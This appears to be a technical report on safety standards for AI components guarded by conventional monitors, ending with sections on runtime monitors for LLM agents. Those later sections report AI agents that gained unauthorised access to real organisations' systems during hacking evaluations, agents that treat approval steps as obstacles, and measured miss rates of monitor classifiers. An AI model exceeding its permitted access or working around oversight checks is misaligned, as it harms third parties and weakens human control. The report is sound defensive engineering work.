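The letter in brackets shows the original level. Option 1 suits a trained network because the network, its framework and its drivers need only ordinary quality management. But each element must meet the original requirement on its own, so the radar guard must brake for every obstacle the requirement covers. If the radar can't distinguish a child from the parked van beside her, the split isn't valid for that case. The engineers then need a better guard or a network that can meet part of the requirement.

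Some of the work stays at ASIL D under every option. The brake controller receives both commands, so a fault in it can defeat both elements. The engineers must also integrate and test the combined system at ASIL D, and the limits on random hardware failures don't change.

If the carmaker runs the guard on the camera computer's Linux system, a faulty camera driver can disable both the guard and the network, so one fault in QM software is enough to cause harm. Without sufficient independence, the guard, the network and the software they share all go back to ASIL D, the strictest automotive level. The carmaker would have to build Linux, the driver and the network to that level, which the split was meant to avoid.

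ISO 26262 distinguishes *freedom from interference*, in which a failure in one element can't spread to another, from *independence*, which also excludes common causes of failure. Partitioning with a hypervisor can provide freedom from interference but not independence, so engineers also have to show that each common cause is implausible or under control. The standard sets no numerical threshold for "sufficient" independence, so the assessor has to judge it.

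The split has a further weakness when one element is a neural network. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, but a network can miss a pedestrian without malfunctioning. Such shortcomings fall under a different automotive standard, ISO 21448, which has no ASILs. An assessor can therefore infer from a QM or ASIL B label how carefully the developers worked, but almost nothing about how many pedestrians the network will miss.

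### How low can the AI component go?

The other documents have different rules for how little assurance the AI component needs when a detector protects against it.

| Document | Lowest grade for the AI component | Grade for its detector |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, ASIL D requirement | QM | ASIL D |
| IEC 61508, AI outside the safety system | No SIL | SIL set by the risk reduction needed |
| SAE ARP4754B, catastrophic failure | DAL C | DAL A |
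| ASTM F3269 | No assurance level | Level set by the hazard |
| IEC 62304 | Class A | Class set by the harm if it fails |

The largest disagreement is within aviation, between ARP4754B and ASTM F3269. ARP4754B is the general guideline for developing aircraft systems. If a catastrophe would require two independent functions to fail, it lets engineers build one to development assurance level (DAL) A and the other to at least DAL C, or both to DAL B. The AI component must therefore meet at least DAL C even if its guard is perfect. ASTM F3269 treats the AI component as an untrusted function and puts the assurance into the monitor, the switch and the recovery function, much as in Simplex. ASTM first wrote F3269 for unmanned aircraft, and a company that wanted to apply it to an airliner would have to persuade the certification authority that this approach can replace the DAL C work.

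SAE and EUROCAE's draft focuses on how a trained model is developed, including how developers specify, collect and check the training data, and how they show that the trained model still behaves the same on the aircraft's computer. EASA's guidance adds in-flight monitoring of whether the inputs stay within the approved operating conditions. Both therefore expect evidence about the model itself as well as protection around it. EASA's guidance isn't law, but aircraft makers need the agency's approval for their aircraft to fly, and they have to justify any other approach to the agency.

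IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 also differ on how far combining two elements can raise the integrity level. Under IEC 61508, two sufficiently independent elements that each have the *systematic capability* for SIL 2, meaning development rigorous enough for that level, can together support SIL 3. Engineers may use this step only once. Under ISO 26262, two ASIL B elements can meet an ASIL D requirement, two grades higher. The scales don't match exactly, so the real difference may be smaller, but a supplier that sells the same pair of controllers for robots and cars could get different answers about what level the pair can support.

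IEC 62304 grades medical software by the harm it could contribute to, from Class A for no unacceptable risk to Class C for possible death or serious injury. Engineers must assume the software will fail, but they may consider protection outside it. Suppose a network sets an infusion pump's dose and a mechanical limiter caps the flow. If no dose below the cap can cause harm, the network can be Class A. If a dose that is safe for an adult could kill a child, the network stays in Class C unless the hospital sets the cap for each patient.

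This standard also sets duties for software of unknown provenance (SOUP). For Classes B and C, the manufacturer must state what each piece of SOUP has to do and what hardware and software it needs, and must check the supplier's published bug lists for anything dangerous. For Class C, the manufacturer must also identify the separation between software items that controls a risk and show that it works. Running the items on different processors is one way to separate them.

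### What an assessor needs to see

Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, reduce the safety argument for a guarded system to three claims. The first is that the monitor detects when the system is leaving its limits and hands control to a conventional controller before the system becomes unsafe. The second is that the conventional controller can then keep the system safe. The third is that neither the AI component nor the monitor can make the conventional controller fail. Partitioning and common-cause analysis support the third claim.

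The draft software part of IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), has an annex on keeping programs on one computer from interfering with each other's memory or timing. The annex is informative, so engineers may use other methods. The new hardware part adds requirements on common-cause failures and diagnostic functions.

The first claim depends on time. ISO 26262 uses the *fault-tolerant time interval*, the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. Detection and reaction must normally fit within it. Suppose the camera image freezes while the car is travelling at 20 metres a second and a pedestrian is 50 metres ahead. The car needs about 33 metres to brake, which leaves about 0.83 seconds for detection and reaction. If the pedestrian is 35 metres ahead, the interval shrinks to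 0.08 seconds, less than three camera frames. No standard fixes the distance, so the result depends on which situations the engineers include and the assessor accepts.

IEC 61508 has a similar concept, the *process safety time*, and also covers how often a guard has to test its own hardware. For a non-redundant guard that faces frequent demands, the 2010 edition gives two options. The test interval plus the reaction time can fit within the process safety time, or the tests can run at least 100 times as often as the demands occur. At nine demands a year, the second option needs a self-test only about every ten hours. That may be enough to find a worn-out component in the guard before the next demand, but the guard still has to check the camera frames many times a second.

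### Duties that stay with the AI component

ISO/PAS 8800 covers the shortcomings of AI in cars that ISO 26262 does not address. A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less international agreement than a full standard. ISO has registered projects for a full *Road Vehicles* series, in which part 1 will cover definitions and part 2 will cover general requirements.

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies the specification to a network that recognises stop signs. The analysis starts with how many signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. It converts this into a chance of missing any one sign, then uses the frame rate, the braking distance and the number of detections that the decision software needs to derive requirements for single frames:

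- The network must detect a stop sign within 80 metres, in the correct location, in 95 per cent of frames.
- If there is no sign, it must not report one in more than 1 per cent of frames.
- It must place a sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

These figures are safe only in combination with the software that uses them. At 30 frames a second, a 1 per cent false detection rate means a false sign about every three seconds, so the car can't brake for a single detection. A car travelling at 20 metres a second gets about 120 frames on the way to a sign, so with a 95 per cent detection rate it would miss about six, which is harmless. But a network that detects 19 signs in every frame and never detects the twentieth also scores 95 per cent. A requirement for each sign, as well as for each frame, would distinguish the two cases.

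Under ISO/PAS 8800, the developers must also report the conditions in which the network falls short, so engineers can protect against them elsewhere in the car. This report gives a guard's designers a list of failures to look for. The developers must also assess how the car's computer differs from the one used for development, which covers many of the compiler and number-format errors described earlier. ISO 26262 still applies to hardware faults and conventional bugs, and Hawkins assumes that other engineers deal with those in the execution platform.

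The National Academies recommend more for the AI component than a guard-based design requires. Their 2025 report calls for redesigned machine-learning components, each with verified accuracy throughout its operating domain and a detector for unfamiliar inputs. It also warns that nobody can fully validate such a detector before deployment, because the unfamiliar objects in the tests may not resemble those on the road. A separate team should therefore specify and collect its own test data. The report advises researchers, industry and government, and has no legal force.

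Winther and Fredriksen take nearly the opposite position. They argue that strict safety requirements limit what AI can do, and that with a proven safety function outside the AI, its mistakes become a reliability problem because they stop the machine instead of hurting someone. They would even let the AI component keep learning in service, because the monitor treats it as a black box. TR 5469, however, warns that continuous learning undermines verification, because the function moves away from the behaviour engineers tested.

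The warning deserves more weight for cars. In Terrosi and colleagues' simulation, the guarded car crashed more often after further training. Winther and Fredriksen's argument holds where the guard covers every dangerous state, as a reactor's shutdown system is meant to. Their car example assumes that lidar or radar with simple rules can handle collision avoidance, but Bansal and colleagues' lidar guard was proven only for stationary or receding obstacles at limited speeds.

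### Runtime safety indicators

UL 4600 requires the developer to write a safety case but does not prescribe an integrity level for the AI component or a particular guard. An assessor checks whether the argument in the safety case covers the topics in the standard and whether the evidence supports it. Once the system is in service, the developer must keep testing the argument with *safety performance indicators*, which measure whether claims in the safety case still hold.

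Suppose the safety case claims that the network requires the guard to intervene at most once in 1,000 hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive an hour a day should then average at most one intervention a day. If the fleet records ten in one day, the claim is almost certainly wrong, because chance alone would produce ten or more only about once in nine million days. The developer has to find the cause and correct the safety case or the car, even if nobody was hurt.

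An indicator based on interventions misses the failures that the guard can't detect. The number of interventions may even fall as the network's remaining mistakes become harder for the guard to recognise. The developer therefore also needs indicators that don't depend on the guard, such as a count of close passes from recorded data. Indicators have no fixed reaction time, because they are meant to test the safety case, not to prevent a particular accident.

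UL 4600 is itself voluntary, and the developer chooses the safety performance indicators and their limits. Weak indicators or loose limits can still satisfy the developer's own safety case, so the assessment depends heavily on the assessor's independence and experience.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes some of these practices a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. These systems include AI that serves as a safety component in running road traffic or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, and AI in certain regulated products such as medical devices. Article 15 requires them to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It lists technical redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve this. A guard with a fallback fits that description, but the Act does not specify an integrity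 level, coverage or reaction time.

Providers must also design the system to record events and allow human oversight, and must monitor its performance after sale. They must report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days. Organisations that use the system must monitor it too. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must stop using it and inform the provider.

These duties are not yet in effect. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties. For uses that the Act lists directly, such as running a gas network, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

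A company might argue that its guard makes the AI component's failures harmless, so the component isn't high-risk. The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Whether a guarded AI component meets the second condition depends on how far the guard can be trusted, and the authorities or courts would have to decide that.

These direct duties mostly do not apply to cars and aircraft because they have their own EU approval laws. The Act instead requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. Vehicle approval law therefore remains the binding requirement for the braking function, and ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 are ways to produce evidence of compliance.

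## Does the approach work for language models and agents?

The standards for guarded systems assume that engineers can specify which outputs are dangerous. For the braking function, engineers can derive the rule from physics, because the car must be able to stop before it reaches an obstacle. There is no similar rule for a language model that answers customers' letters, because it can produce any text, and whether a sentence does harm depends on who reads it and why. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a model that rewrites a text for a user. The guard cannot detect whether the user is a non-native speaker who wants better English or a student who wants to hide plagiarism.

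An *agent* is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as changing a database record or sending an email, and ordinary software carries them out. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) lists five reasons why conventional tests work poorly for agents. One is that a requirement such as "escalate appropriately" is incomplete and depends on the context. Another is that an agent can take different steps from the same starting state, so a passed test is weak evidence about the next run.

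### Hazards that are hard to list

Hazards are easier to predict when a language model has a narrow job. A medical-advice system never needs its language model to explain how to make a chemical weapon, so its developers can rule out such requests. The maker of a general-purpose model has to consider every use anyone might find for it.

Long testing may not reveal the hazards either. Bloomfield and Rushby pass on an example from the safety researcher Philip Koopman. Suppose one system has 100 serious faults, each of which causes a failure once in 100 million requests. Another has 100,000 serious faults, each of which causes a failure once in 100 billion requests. Both systems fail about once in a million requests:

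100 × 10⁻⁸ = 100,000 × 10⁻¹¹ = 10⁻⁶

After a billion requests, the first system's developers will have seen practically all of its faults and can write a rule against each, while the second system's developers will have seen only about 1 per cent of its faults. Bloomfield and Rushby expect language models to resemble the second system, so as models improve, minor failures may become rarer while serious ones hardly decline.

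*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes an "operational envelope" that lists what an agent may do. For example, an agent that looks for money laundering may flag suspicious transactions and file reports, but it may not approve loans or tell customers that the company has reported them. Developers can easily enforce the ban on loans by leaving out the loan-approval function. The ban on disclosure is much harder to enforce, because the agent could reveal a report in countless wordings.

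Tuan and Sanyal use the envelope to generate tests before deployment, not to detect failures during operation. They also report a trial at a Vietnamese bank in which an agent missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a misconfigured rule in the host software removed the accents from Vietnamese names. A second matching program with its own name conversion could have caught this error without a language model.

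### Outputs that software can check

A guard has a much easier task when checking an answer takes less skill than finding it. This is true of Sha's list-sorting example, and it can be true when a language model plans deliveries. A short program can add up each lorry's load and each driver's hours, and reject a plan that exceeds a limit. Bloomfield and Rushby say it doesn't matter how a model arrived at a plan, a design or a piece of code if properly verified tools accept the result.

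Developers often return the checker's error report to the model and ask for another attempt, which makes a weak checker more dangerous. If a checker wrongly accepts one bad plan in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts one of 20 bad plans in a row is about 2 per cent.

A model can also supply a machine-readable proof with its answer. Suppose it recommends 350 milligrams of a drug because the patient weighs 70 kilograms and the limit is 5 milligrams per kilogram. A checker can confirm that 5 × 70 = 350. But if the patient is a baby who weighs 7 kilograms, the proof is still valid but the dose is ten times too high, so the checker has to get the weight from the hospital's records, not from the model. Bloomfield and Rushby expect only limited assurance from such checkers in general-purpose systems, where looking up the facts is itself unreliable.

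Some outputs cannot be checked by any tool. An aircraft simulator may not handle a design whose left and right sides differ, and no program can reliably judge a strategy for a real-world conflict.

### Actions that pass through a narrow interface

A program can check an agent's actions if they all take the same route, even if nobody can check the agent's reasoning. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes an agent at a plant that dries air to a frost point of about −40 °C. The agent can change settings only through one piece of software, which applies the same fixed checks to every command. The software checks whether the agent may change the setting, whether the new value is within range and whether a person has recently intervened. It also limits the size of each step, the total change per hour and the time between changes.

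These checks limit the damage but do not show that a change is wise. *OperAItor* (2026), a design for chemical plants, prevents its agent from changing alarm limits or bypassing the safety system. The software can carry out a command that passes the design's interface check, but the command may still fail to solve the problem.

The agent's interface determines how exactly a monitor can apply a rule. *Tether* (2026) gives the example of a rule against uploading a copy of a confidential file. A monitor can apply this rule exactly if the agent has separate functions for copying and writing files, but can only approximate it if the agent types free-form commands to the operating system, because the monitor then has only a line of text to check.

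Fixed checks make agents somewhat less efficient. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) tested them with a scripted planner that did not know the rules, and found that they added a median of two actions and one round of planning. Fixed checks can also help an agent finish its work. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), small programs that compared each action with a database raised the share of completed tasks by blocking changes that would have made a task impossible to complete.

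### Observing an action or holding it

*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) presents AgenticRV, an architecture for connecting such monitors to agents. It distinguishes between observing an event and holding an action until the monitors have checked it. Suppose an agent repairs a failed computer system and then sends a report that contains a password. A monitor that only observes can record the password, but only after the report has been sent. If the software holds the request to send the report, a monitor can block it.

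A monitor may also give no answer because it has crashed or taken too long. A system that *fails open* then lets the action proceed, and one that *fails closed* blocks it. Ferrando proves that AgenticRV prevents every unsafe action under four conditions:

- Every action passes through a point where the software can hold it.
- The software judges and carries out one action at a time, so each judgement takes account of what has really happened.
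- A mandatory monitor rejects every unsafe action before the software releases it.
- A rejection or a monitor failure blocks the action.

Most of the difficulty is in the third condition, because engineers still have to write rules that recognise every unsafe action, and they need trustworthy facts to apply those rules to. For example, if the agent claims that a manager has approved a repair, the application has to verify the approval independently instead of relying on the claim.

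Ferrando's main experiment used no language model, only seven scripted sequences of actions containing six unsafe requests and 28 safe ones. One monitor, written in temporal logic, required a recent approval and a recent backup point before a repair. The other checked each report's destination and text. Each monitor alone let two unsafe requests through, but together they blocked all six and none of the safe ones.

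A second experiment spread the work over two interfaces. With complete information, the monitors again made no mistakes. When Ferrando removed the labels that linked each approval to an incident, an approval for one incident let through a report about another. When the approval monitor received events from only one interface, the approvals did not reach it, and it blocked both legitimate reports.

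A language model took part in only four runs, each illustrating one case. The evaluation therefore shows that the parts work together but doesn't measure what share of a real agent's dangerous actions they would catch. Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, since the first monitor added about 0.3 milliseconds to a held action, although that monitor did no real checking. Isolation is a bigger concern because AgenticRV, a Python package, does not protect monitors from malicious code in the same process. A safety function would therefore need a separately partitioned guard.

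### A plant setting, with the checker out of action

Suppose a language model adjusts the cooling of a chemical reactor. The reactor runs at 80 °C with a coolant flow of 100 litres a minute. A checking program accepts flows between 80 and 150 litres a minute and changes of up to 10 litres a minute at a time. If the temperature reaches 95 °C, a separate conventional interlock stops the chemical feed and makes the reactor safe. Now suppose the checking program hangs.

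The model might misread an operator's note and propose cutting the flow to 40 litres. Or it might detect that the coolant is warmer than usual, with the reactor heating up by 0.5 °C a minute, and propose a flow of 110 litres, which would stop the rise.

| Checking program | Wrong proposal: 40 litres | Right proposal: 110 litres |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Rejects it | Accepts it, and the temperature stabilises |
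| Hangs, system fails open | The reactor heats up until the interlock acts | The temperature stabilises |
| Hangs, system fails closed | The flow stays at 100 litres and nothing happens | The reactor heats up until the interlock acts |

Failing closed is better here only because the interlock still works. Without the interlock, blocking a correct proposal would be as dangerous as accepting a wrong one. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) therefore keeps existing interlocks in place and never lets the language model execute commands itself. If its validator rejects a proposal, a conventionally engineered fallback takes over.

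A blocked action also needs a deadline. At 0.5 °C a minute, the reactor takes 30 minutes to heat from 80 to 95 °C. If an operator needs 10 minutes to respond, the system must raise the alarm within 20 minutes to avoid a shutdown. *From Detection to Action* (2026) uses a similar rule, in which the safety system takes control if the agents find no safe plan in the time allowed.

Failing open also limits the risk reduction that can be credited to the checker. If the checker is unavailable 1 per cent of the time, one dangerous proposal in 100 gets through even if its rules are perfect, so its probability of failure on demand cannot be below 10⁻². The true figure may be higher, because an overloaded computer can delay the checker and give the model old temperature readings at the same time. If the checker fails closed, the same outages block useful changes instead.

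### Who noticed the misconfigured test environments

Ferrando's first condition, that every action passes through a point of control, depends on how people set up the system. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a long-standing misconfiguration left machines used to test agents' hacking skills connected to the internet, though Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, thought they were isolated. In six test runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems at three organisations.

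The earliest incidents date from April. Anthropic identified all three incidents by 24 July, a day after it began searching 141,006 recorded runs. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed anything. OpenAI (2026) says Irregular told it on 29 July about a misconfigured environment in tests of OpenAI's models.

The UK's AI Security Institute noticed a separate problem sooner. It had deliberately allowed internet access in a test that began on 25 July. On 28 July its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. This kind of monitoring can work without any information about what an agent is trying to do. A conventional program on a separate machine could also have checked, before each test started, whether the supposedly isolated computers could reach the internet.

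But an alarm can prevent harm only if someone acts on it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and the staff on duty decided to let the evaluation continue. Weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### A second model as the detector

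A second language model can judge actions for which nobody has written a rule. In OpenAI's programming agent Codex, a separate agent reviews requests to act outside Codex's usual sandbox. OpenAI says the main agent is trained to finish the task, so it can treat an approval step as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether the action should go ahead.

A separate task does not make the reviewer's errors independent. Daniel Vaughan (2026), who writes about Codex, points out that the reviewer and the model it checks belong to the same family and may share blind spots. Choosing a different supplier may not solve this, since models from different companies can make the same errors too. The two models may also run on the same servers, where a fault like Anthropic's misrouted requests could affect both. If both are given the same misleading document, it may mislead both.

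Anthropic's Claude Code uses a model as a *classifier* to decide which actions it may take without asking the user. The classifier's miss rate differs greatly between tests.

| Test | Dangerous actions | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Actions from real use that exceeded the user's request | 52 | 17% |
| Dangerous commands planted in test sessions | 1,053 | 11% |
| Stress test that varied the clarity of the instructions and the possible damage | 142 | 81% |

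The first result comes from Anthropic's evaluation, as summarised by the website gu-log (2026). It is based on only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from 8 to 30 per cent. The second, reported by the website Hyrax, also comes from an Anthropic study. The third comes from a separate test described in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, in which another Claude model helped to decide which actions were dangerous. Even the best result narrowly fails to meet the 10 per cent limit for SIL 1.

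People did much worse in the study with planted commands, stopping only 143 of the 1,053. The share they blocked also fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. In everyday use, users reject only 3 per cent of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. A second model can therefore clearly improve on a person who approves almost everything, even if it is too unreliable for a safety function.

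Reducing false alarms can increase misses. The classifier's first stage wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions and missed 6.6 per cent of the 52 real cases. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) analyses this trade-off mathematically and shows that calibration can guarantee a chosen average error rate, though sometimes only by blocking everything. Ray also warns that an agent may propose something different after a block, so error rates measured on recorded actions may not hold in use.

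The classifier appears to fail closed. Finisky's *Inside Claude Code's YOLO Classifier*, a blogger's analysis of the code, finds that an error, a timeout or an unreadable verdict counts as a block. Anthropic also applies fixed prohibitions before the classifier runs, so a mistaken verdict cannot override them.

The reactor could use the same order of checks. If the temperature is rising and the model proposes reducing the flow from 100 to 90 litres, the change is within every fixed limit. A second model might flag it as the wrong response to a rising temperature. If the second model misses it, the interlock still stops the feed at 95 °C.
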